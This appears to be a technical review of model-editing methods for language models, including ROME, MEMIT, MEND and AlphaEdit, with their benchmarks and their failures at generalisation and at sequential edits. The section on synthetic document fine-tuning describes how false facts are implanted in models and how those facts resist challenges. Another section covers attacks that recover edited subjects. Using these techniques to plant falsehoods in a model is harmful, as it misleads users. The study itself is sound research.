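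Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson". During training, MEND applies a trial edit and measures two losses. The first is low if the edited model gives the same answer to a paraphrase, such as "Who is the UK PM?", and the second is low if its predictions on an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for, stay the same. Training adjusts the editor networks to reduce a weighted sum of these losses over many different edits, so MEND's inductive bias comes largely from the paraphrases and unrelated questions chosen for training.

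*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND, once trained, made 10,000 updates to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME needed over 12 hours. But training takes hours or days, and a separate editor must be trained for each model. MEND was still in use in 2026, when *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* trained it with three unrelated inputs for every edit.

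### The original tests

Meng and colleagues first compared these editors on zsRE, an existing set of questions with true answers. Each of their 10,000 records had a fact to insert, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. ROME produced the requested answer in 99.8% of cases, fine-tuning in 99.6% and a version of MEND trained on zsRE in 99.4%. On paraphrases, ROME did well but scored lower than the editors trained on zsRE. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was between 23% and 25% for every editor, compared with 24.2% for the original model. The test could hardly detect damage, because a randomly chosen fact is unlikely to be close enough to the edited one to be affected.

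They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that a model initially finds unlikely. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbours, meaning other organisations that really are based in Ankara. An edit passes a prompt about the university if "Glasgow" becomes more probable than "Ankara", and it passes a neighbour prompt if "Ankara" stays ahead. The results, in per cent, were:

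| Editor | GPT-2 XL: edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | GPT-J: edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
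| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Almost every editor could make the model repeat the new fact, but all except ROME had trouble with one or both of the harder tests. Constrained fine-tuning overfitted to one wording. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, one prompt produced text about Curie developing vaccines, while another produced text about him discovering radium. Unconstrained fine-tuning changed the model's answers about other subjects, and in GPT-J it led to wrong answers on nearly 90% of neighbour prompts. MEND had both problems, and its edit to Curie also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine.

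Training MEND on CounterFact fixed its failures on paraphrases but made it worse at leaving neighbouring subjects unchanged. A plausible reason is that MEND's standard training draws its unrelated examples at random, so the loss doesn't penalise an edit about Curie for changing what the model says about other physicists.

ROME's scores slightly overstate how well its edits worked. The paraphrase score counts a case as a full success even if the new answer is only slightly more probable than the old one. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer was 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on the editing prompt, but only 63 points more probable on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers compared text generated after ROME edits with text generated after constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text the more consistent with the inserted fact, but they found it somewhat less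 fluent.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) extends CounterFact's format from facts to over 1,200 moral judgements. For example, one edit changes what "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". The action replaces the subject, and ROME computes its key at the action's last token.

### Fine-tuning reconsidered

Fine-tuning's poor reputation for editing facts came partly from how researchers used it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that editing studies trained a model on each fact until it had learned it and never returned to that fact, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. With 1,000 zsRE facts and Llama-3-8B, switching to several passes was enough to raise one fine-tuning method from 75% to 99.7% success on the edited prompts,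 and from 67% to 92% on paraphrases. Updating on several facts at a time also did less damage to the model's general abilities.

This finding shows that a training schedule can introduce its own bias, but it doesn't overturn the CounterFact comparison, which judged edits one at a time. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) also found that well-configured fine-tuning beat the specialised editors on text that can't be reduced to a subject, a relation and an answer.

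Yang and colleagues then tested how the choice of weights to fine-tune affects generalisation. In Llama-3-8B they tried 160 locations, five sets of weights in each of 32 layers, and they ran similar experiments on two other models. Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the edited prompts, much as Hase and colleagues would predict, but generalisation to paraphrases varied by location. It was best in early layers, around 3 to 8, declined in the middle and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Changing a whole layer generalised better than changing one matrix, but did more harm to other abilities.

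Meng and colleagues had seen a starker contrast when they edited GPT-2 XL to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. After they fine-tuned attention weights in a late layer, the model gave the new location in response to the editing prompt but still described a symbol of France when asked what the Eiffel Tower was. After a ROME edit, it described a symbol of Rome. The two edits differed in both method and position in the network, so Yang and colleagues' results are better evidence that position matters. Both sets of results suggest that an editor should choose a layer by how well edits there work on paraphrases, since editing almost any layer can produce the right answer to the original prompt.

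### Detecting and reversing an edit

The simple structure that helps a rank-one edit generalise also makes the edit easy to analyse. Subtracting the weights before the edit from those after it gives Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Multiplying this difference by C gives Λk*ᵀ, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the secret key k*. In the two-dimensional example, the difference is [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]], and multiplying it by C gives [[0, 0], [1.6, 1.6]], so the key lies along the direction (1, 1).

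Sun and colleagues turned this into an attack. They compute keys for a list of candidate subjects and select the subjects whose keys best match the recovered direction. The attack identified 99% of the edited subjects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after batches of 100 edits by ROME's successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit. To find out what the edit changed about each subject, the attacker tries candidate prompts and looks for one where the model's prediction has become unusually certain. For the MEMIT edits, the correct prompt ranked first about half the time and in the top 20 for 94% of subjects. The attacker can then run that prompt on the original model to get the old answer.

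This is a serious problem for anyone who edits a model to remove private information, because publishing both the original and edited versions can reveal what they wanted to hide. The attack needs candidate lists that include the right subjects and prompts. As a defence, Sun and colleagues mix the keys of unrelated subjects into the update while preserving its effect on the intended ones. At a moderate strength, this moved the true subjects' average rank among the candidates down from 51 to 394, with no loss of editing success for MEMIT. Stronger versions of the defence began to damage the edits.

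Someone without the original weights can still recover the new answer from the edited matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made hundreds of ROME edits and trained one layer of the model to output the inserted answer when given an edited matrix. On new edits, the trained model was correct 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was at least 87% for types of fact it had not been trained on.

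Researchers can often undo a ROME edit without knowing what it was. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit has to be strong enough to override the old answer, so it should be among the largest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). Removing that component restored the model's original next token for 87% of edits, and removing the top 11 did so for 94.5%.

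Newer models were harder to repair. In Llama-3-8B, the edit was spread over several components, and removing 15 of them restored 80% of the original answers. The best result for Qwen2.5-7B was 63%. Removing that many components to undo a rank-one change must also remove part of the original matrix, which probably explains why the method was better at erasing the new answer than at recovering the old one.

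An edit can also weaken without anyone trying to remove it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on unrelated data usually made earlier edits less successful, so a developer who fine-tunes an edited model needs to check the edited facts again.

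## Testing whether the model uses the new fact

Suppose a ROME edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris", does the same for paraphrases, and still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. A user then asks which country the Space Needle is in. The edit didn't mention France, so the model has to combine the new fact with its existing knowledge that Paris is in France. If it answers "the United States", it contradicts its own answer about the city, even though it has passed all of CounterFact's tests.

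### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that have to change after an edit. Some edits have far more of them than others. Moving Rome to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change fewer other facts.

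Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits that add recent facts from the Wikidata knowledge base and 2,000 that insert false ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions, which belong to six tests. The examples below use the Space Needle where they can and Prince where they can't:

| What the edited model should do | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the edit with a fact about the new object | Which country is the Space Needle's city in? | France |
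| Combine the edit with a fact about another subject | Which city has the observation tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Paris |
| Follow a logical rule | Who is the sibling of Prince's new sibling? | Prince |
| Recognise another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | the new sibling |
| Keep other correct answers to the same question | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from the new one? | Tyka Nelson |
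| Keep the subject's other properties | How tall is the Space Needle? | 184 metres |

The researchers scored a question only if the edit had worked and the model had already answered correctly about the other facts involved. For example, they would not have scored the country question if the model had failed to give the correct location of Paris.

Average accuracy was still only 38 to 66% for methods that edit weights. When questions used another name for the subject, accuracy was at least 87% in every setting. In GPT-2 XL, however, ROME scored about 38% on each of the two combination tests, 27% on logical rules and 38% on the subject's other properties. Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of the model's wrong answers after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 27% of these cases, a reply such as "unknown" in 31%, and some other wrong answer or unrelated text in 42%. So most of these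 edits had disturbed the related facts without correctly updating them.

The best method left the weights unchanged and put a sentence such as "Imagine that the Space Needle would have been in Paris" before the question. In LLaMA-7B, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could often work out the consequences of a new fact given in the prompt, but did much worse when the fact had been edited into its weights.

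### Questions that need several facts

The country question is a two-hop question because answering it takes two linked facts. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of multi-hop questions. It has over 9,000 questions with two to four hops that involve false edits, and 1,868 that involve real changes, such as a new prime minister. One question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

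Every chain consists of facts that GPT-J could recall individually before the edit, apart from the new ones. Each question has three wordings, and the model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. These are the results for GPT-J on 3,000 of the questions with false edits, in per cent:

| Editor | Recalls the edited fact | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the multi-hop question | Answers it when prompted to reason in steps |
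|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After ROME edits, the model could recall all the necessary facts for 84.6% of the questions but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. On the real changes, ROME inserted every fact successfully, but multi-hop accuracy was 0.3%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the editors were hard-coding an answer rather than integrating a fact. GPT-J's weak reasoning can't account for the drop, since it answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before editing.

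The way ROME works suggests two reasons for the drop. First, its search for the new value doesn't optimise for whether later layers can use that value to look up the country. Second, a question can refer to the Space Needle indirectly, as in "the observation tower built for the 1962 World's Fair". The edited layer then receives a key computed from "Fair" and may not retrieve the new value. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases in GPT-J, with 240 questions that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it second. It also tests each hop separately, which helps distinguish a failed edit from a failure to combine two facts.

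A correct final answer can also be misleading, since "France" would be right even if the model had placed the Space Needle in Lyon. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter score that gives credit only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain. The score works only for models that write out their steps.

### Surface compliance

An edit can look weaker even on the fact it was meant to change if the test gives the model less help. Many studies score answers with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer when checking each later one, whatever the model would have written. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) applied a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. The model scored 91% on the edited facts with teacher forcing but 60% when it had to generate the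 whole answer. It chose the new answer in 43% of multiple-choice questions and got 8% of multi-hop questions right. The paper's own method, which also trains on examples of good and bad responses to unrelated prompts, raised the score to 83% for generated answers, 63% for multiple-choice questions and 18% for multi-hop questions.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the multiple-choice gap more closely. The researchers used three recent editors to correct 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one, with "uncertain" as a third option in some versions of the test. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model generates the new answer to an open question but doesn't select it from the list.

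| Editor | New answer, teacher forcing | New answer, generated freely | New answer, chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit made the model generate the new answer four times as often, but raised the rate at which it chose that answer by only eight percentage points. The edit also made the new answer much more probable than the old one in response to the open question, so a large shift in probability doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the new answer either. When given an "uncertain" option, the models edited by RLEdit and UltraEdit chose it far more often than the original model did.

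Gu and colleagues describe surface compliance as pervasive, which seems too strong given how well AlphaEdit did. The test is also demanding because it shows the model the old answer. If an edit only raised the probability of the new answer after one question, there is no reason to expect it to affect a choice between two letters. But users often mention outdated facts, so an edit that fails when they do is of limited use.

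Even AlphaEdit's changes mostly failed when the prompt contained a short passage supporting the old answer. The share of new answers fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the 14.0% for the unedited model given the same kind of passage. Changing a fact again was also harder. The researchers replaced the 1,000 corrections with false answers and then restored them. AlphaEdit's model chose the restored answers only 56.8% of the time, although the first round of edits had used the same facts.

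### What fitting the edit leaves open

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that the text of an edit doesn't determine what a model should do with any other text. They see this as a more basic obstacle to passing these tests than bad editor design, which might also cause failures.

Suppose the edit consists of one sentence, x₁ to xₙ, and the target distribution p gives that sentence a probability of 1. The KL divergence between this target and the model's distribution P is then

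KL(p‖P) = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + ... + log P(xₙ | x₁ ... xₙ₋₁)]

The total loss is zero exactly when the model gives each token of the sentence a probability of 1 after the tokens before it. For "The Space Needle is in Paris", the last term depends on the probability of "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in". None of the terms includes the prompt "Which country is the Space Needle in?", so a model could answer it with "France", "the United States" or "Paris" and still have a loss of zero.

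Ye and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability: data cannot distinguish between models that differ only on prompts to which the data gives zero probability. At least three rules fit the Space Needle edit, much as several rules fit the photographs of birds:

| Rule the model might follow after the edit | "The Space Needle is in" | "The height of the Space Needle is" | "Which country is the Space Needle in?" |
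|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in Paris, with all that follows | Paris | 184 metres | France |
| Answer "Paris" to prompts about its city | Paris | 184 metres | the United States |
| Answer "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up | Paris | Paris | Paris |

Many settings of the weights can also produce exactly the same outputs, which the researchers call parameter non-identifiability.

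Real editors minimise more than this loss. ROME's additional terms rule out some bad solutions, but none of them refers to France. Which of the remaining solutions the editor finds depends on inductive bias, which comes from the original model, the weights the editor may change and how it searches for the change.

An editor could add the consequences to the training data, so that the country question is no longer new. This takes more data and computation, and Ye and colleagues think it defeats the purpose of a quick edit. MEND instead learns a bias from examples, but learning a good one requires examples of well-edited models, which are hard to obtain. Most researchers have tried to design a good bias by hand, using what they know about how models recall facts, as in ROME and MEMIT.

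### How a designed bias goes wrong

MEMIT searches for a new state at the last token of the subject's name. The intended rule is "when the question is about the Space Needle's location, answer Paris". But the state at "Needle" is present whatever question follows, so the same edit could install the rule "when the Space Needle is mentioned, answer Paris".

Ye and colleagues checked this on EVOKE, a set of 1,489 false edits that its designers built to detect overfitting. One edit changes the birthplace of Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. A test then gives the prompt "The profession of Spike Hughes is" and compares the probability of "Philadelphia" with that of "musician". Another asks where someone else comes from. The table shows how often the new object was more probable than the correct answer:

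| Model | Same subject, different property: unedited | After MEMIT | Different subject, same property: unedited | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 70.3% | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 18.6% |

So the edits were largely confined to their subject but spread to its other properties. CounterFact's neighbour prompts wouldn't detect most of this problem because they change the subject and keep the property. ROME, which penalises essence drift, did only somewhat better than MEMIT, at 51 to 67% on the same-subject test. These figures come from comparing two particular answers, so they don't mean that the model would give "Philadelphia" as a profession that often.

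The search procedure also tends to produce very long vectors because its high learning rate leads to large steps. ROME and MEMIT search for the new state with a learning rate of 0.5, and most of their successors have copied this setting. These methods shrink any vector that exceeds a limit, but in Llama-3.1-8B the results were still far longer than the states the model normally computes for a subject. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 brought them into the normal range.

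Lowering the learning rate also reduced overfitting. Plain MEMIT with the lower rate did better than MEMIT-LTI on every measure in the test, including the success of the edit itself. MEMIT-LTI is a version of MEMIT with three additional loss terms meant to keep recall of an edited fact similar to normal recall. One plausible explanation is that a very long vector masks the other information about the subject in the state.

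This is a striking result for such a small change, though it comes from one model, and the researchers also raised the limit on the number of search steps from 25 to 100. They didn't try MEMIT-LTI at the lower learning rate, so its loss terms may still help. The experiment does show that a setting with little effect on whether an edit succeeds can have a large effect on how it generalises. Someone comparing two editors should tune the learning rate of both before attributing a difference in results to their designs.

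### Asking the same questions in a chat

The second half of the work by Ye and colleagues suggests the opposite. Most editing benchmarks give the model an unfinished sentence and measure the probability of the next few tokens. The researchers instead gave chat models EVOKE's multi-hop questions as ordinary user messages, with the default system prompt and no instruction to reason in steps. One question was "What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from?", to which the answer after the edit is cheesesteaks.

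Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply for factuality from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the reply clearly uses the new fact to reach its conclusion, and a 0 usually means that it relies on the old one. On a sample of 100 replies the grades agreed closely with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.88. The average grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, were:

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
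|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME, a 2022 method, scored much higher than the earlier work suggested it would. On Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies after ROME edits got full marks and 24.2% got zero, so the model mostly either used the new fact properly or ignored it. In one reply that scored zero after a MEMIT edit, the model began with the new fact, then withdrew it and answered from the old one.

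The researchers attribute this to the model already knowing how to combine facts. If each relation is treated as a function, the edit sets location(Space Needle) = Paris, and the model had already learned country(Paris) = France. Its training as a chat assistant also taught it a general procedure for breaking a question into parts and applying such functions in turn. If the edit changes the first function correctly and leaves the second function and the procedure intact, the model can work out that the Space Needle is in France, even though nobody trained it on that question. When the model has to complete an unfinished sentence instead, it has no room to carry out the procedure.

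They also report that generalisation improves with the ability of the model, since the scores for MEMIT rise from 47 to 61 down the table. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only four models, from different families, and the smallest already achieves most of the top score with about a twentieth of the largest model's parameters.

The replies suggest that the edit produces only a correct first step, followed by normal reasoning, rather than an integrated belief. Among the correct replies from Qwen3.5-9B after ROME edits, 81.3% stated the first fact and then reasoned to the second. To answer the country question this way, the model first writes that the Space Needle is in Paris, which is almost the sentence that the edit inserted. "Paris" is then part of the text, and the model can recall its country without help from the edit. This would explain the pattern of full marks and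 zeros, and why GPT-J did better in MQuAKE when it reasoned in steps. It would also explain how a model can do well in the chat test while still preferring the new object on 67% of prompts about the subject's other properties.

Ye and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the unedited model also reasoned step by step in 75% of its correct answers. If that is how a model uses the facts it learned in training, we shouldn't require an edited fact to produce the final answer directly. A developer who wants a chatbot to give up-to-date answers may need only a reliable first step.

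Some of the published replies are harder to classify. One edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. Asked where that language has official status, Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed places in India and Sri Lanka, but it also described the play as a Tamil epic poem, so the edit affected more than the language. Another edit replaced English with German in a question about language families. Both languages are Germanic, so the correct answer is the same either way, and only the reasoning in the reply shows that the model used the edit.

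The chat test also used only one edit at a time. Jung and colleagues found that another chat model had a multi-hop accuracy of 8% after a long series of AlphaEdit edits. The two studies scored answers differently, but a procedure for combining facts helps little if accumulated edits have damaged the facts or the procedure.

If a model uses a new fact mostly through its normal reasoning, a developer could also supply the fact as text and leave the weights unchanged. MeLLo, a system that Zhong and colleagues proposed along with their benchmark, stores edits as sentences. It splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part and checks each answer against the most relevant stored sentence. With GPT-J it answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions correctly, about as many as the unedited model had with the original facts. Accuracy fell to 14.2% when the store held the edits for all 3,000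 questions, though MEMIT's accuracy was only 5.4% with the same number of edits. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model once to reason from retrieved facts, after which a new edit requires only a new entry in the store.

### Implanting a fact with documents

A model that has really learned a fact should also use it without being asked about it, and should stick to it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for both in *Believe It or Not*. They define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

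Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. One such fact is that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. A language model then writes 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared the results with those from AlphaEdit and from the most convincing of 20 system prompts for each fact.

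The tasks for testing how far a fact had spread depended on it only indirectly. For the cake fact, they included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models trained on documents usually applied the false fact, as did prompted models. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often conveying only one aspect of the fact.

The researchers then told the models that they had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This had little effect on the models trained on documents but made the prompted ones drop the false fact much more often. The difference was similar in a four-turn debate against another model that pointed out contradictions. Qwen3-32B also kept to its implanted facts when given up to 1,200 tokens to reason. In one case it wrote that 350°F was the common advice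 but still recommended 450°F.

This makes the chat results for ROME harder to interpret. A system prompt was enough to make a model apply a false fact in practical tasks, so applying a fact is weak evidence that the model would keep to it when challenged. Ye and colleagues did not challenge their edited models in that way. AlphaEdit's failure, though, suggests that some edits fail even when chat models are asked ordinary questions.

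The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short statements with a subject and an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single-sentence claims. If a claim was too short, the model couldn't connect it to the others. If it was too long, the state at the subject's last token included unrelated context, and the edit attached the new answer to that context as well. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve the results.

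An experiment on the training data comes closest to testing the argument about identifiability. The researchers kept the number of texts at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. Using more varied texts made little difference to how well the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved the model's answers about indirect consequences. Varied documents spell out many of these consequences and show the fact in use, whereas paraphrases leave them open. Ye and colleagues set this approach aside as too costly for editing. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80.

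An implanted fact can spread even when the weight change has low rank. Rank-one changes to each adapted matrix also implanted facts reliably, as long as training went through the documents ten times instead of once. ROME's update also has rank one, but it changes only one matrix.

The method has clear limits. When the false fact was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to separate true statements from false ones by their activations in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each classifier on a fact left out of its training. The classifiers labelled most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about plausible earlier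 events. These results don't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods that were detected, since the classifiers may have relied on quirks of the synthetic documents, which use words such as "surprising" unusually often.

Training on so many documents about one subject also made the model bring it up where it didn't belong. After learning false trial results for Relyvrio, an ALS drug, one model cited the drug in advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding the ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag, which led the model to associate talking about the subject with the tag. The model saw the tag during training but did not learn to produce it. Even with both measures, the models mentioned their implanted facts somewhat more often than the original model did.

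## Making many edits without damaging the model

A developer who wants to keep a model up to date may have to change thousands of facts, but ROME edits one at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that ROME worked for 10 edits in a row in GPT-J, but its scores were already falling at 32. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer the higher probability on 50.2% of edited prompts, and the correct answer the higher probability on 50.2% of neighbour prompts. Because each test compares only two answers, a model that had lost all its knowledge would also score about 50%.

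### Why edits interfere

A rank-one update also shifts the outputs for keys that overlap with its own, including the keys of earlier edits. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit made the key (1, 1) return (1, 3) and left the matrix [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]. Suppose a second edit should make (1, 0) return (1, 1.4) instead of (1, 0.4). The same formula gives

[[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]] + [[0, 0], [1, 0]] = [[1, 0], [1.4, 2.6]]

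The second fact is now stored exactly, but (1, 1) returns (1, 4) instead of (1, 3), so the second edit has damaged the first. The matrix [[1, 0], [1.4, 1.6]] would store both facts. An editor can find this matrix by solving for both facts together, but not by making the second edit without a record of the first.

### MEMIT: solving for a whole batch

MEMIT solves for all the new facts at once. Let the columns of K₁ be their keys, and let the columns of R be the differences between the values the editor wants and those the layer returns. The update that minimises the squared error over old and new facts is

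Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. A larger weight protects existing outputs better but makes the edit store new facts less exactly. ROME treats the new fact as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT only minimises the error on it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two objectives. Because MEMIT allows some error, it has a simple formula for editing facts in batches.

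MEMIT also spreads its edits across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds a state at layer 8, at the last subject token, that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that state and the current one. This alters the activations in later layers, so MEMIT recomputes them before changing layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference. It continues until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

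With 10,000 edits in one batch, MEMIT scored 98.9% on edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbours, compared with the unedited model's 83.5% on neighbours. But facts change over time, so developers can't always wait to collect a batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time. The neighbour score kept falling as edits were added, although MEMIT forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

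### AlphaEdit: projecting the update

A weight change Δ has no effect on a key k if Δk = 0. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use this to protect existing knowledge. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. They discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and make the rest the columns of a matrix Û. The projection is

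P = ÛÛᵀ

If the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero, PK₀ = 0, and so

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If (1, 0) is the only key to preserve in the two-dimensional example, P is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and an edit can change only the second column of W. If (0, 1) must also be preserved, P is zero and no edit is possible.

AlphaEdit chooses the projected update that best stores the new facts, with one penalty on its size and another on its effect on the keys of earlier edits, K_p:

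ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The projection guarantees that the layer's outputs for the sampled keys, and for any mixture of them, stay the same however large the update is. Outputs for other keys can still change, and only the penalty protects earlier edits. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the cut-off also allows updates along some directions that the preserved keys use slightly.

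After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its neighbour score was 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit was a large improvement over MEMIT, but many neighbouring facts still changed.

The projection may contribute little to AlphaEdit's performance. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceed AlphaEdit's cut-off in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so P is almost the identity matrix and removes very little of an update. Switching the projection off barely changed the results, but making the penalty on the update's size very weak caused the model to collapse. A lower cut-off, which makes the projection stronger, improved the neighbour score but sharply reduced success on edited prompts and paraphrases. Fang and colleagues found that adding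 the projection to other editors improved their editing scores by 28% on average, so it may matter more for those methods.

Protection also weakens some edits more than others. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of a single edit, the layer's output moves only ρ/(1 + ρ) of the way to its target, where ρ measures how much room the constraints leave for changing the output for that key. The edit makes 90% of the planned change when ρ is 9, but only half when ρ is 1. Across 500 requests from zsRE, the 95th percentile of ρ was 49 times the 5th, so a single setting for all edits can be too weak for some facts and too strong for others.

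### Thousands of edits in sequence

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on how large the edited weights can become after t edits. If an editing method ignores earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to t. If it penalises changes to earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, the limit grows with log t. If each step gives the same solution as making all the edits so far in a single batch, the limit stays constant.

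Their own method does this without solving the whole batch again. With old and new facts weighted equally, each new fact changes W to

W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where A is the sum of kkᵀ over the preserved keys and all the edits so far, including the new one. The editor has to keep a copy of the original model to compute k and v. The match with batch editing is exact only for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets, which excludes MEMIT's usual way of dividing the work.

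With one edit per step on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. On Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still produced 91.3% of the new answers after 10,000 edits. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. Locality, which measures whether the model keeps its original output on unrelated prompts, was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Stable weights and good general test scores therefore don't guarantee that individual facts have survived.

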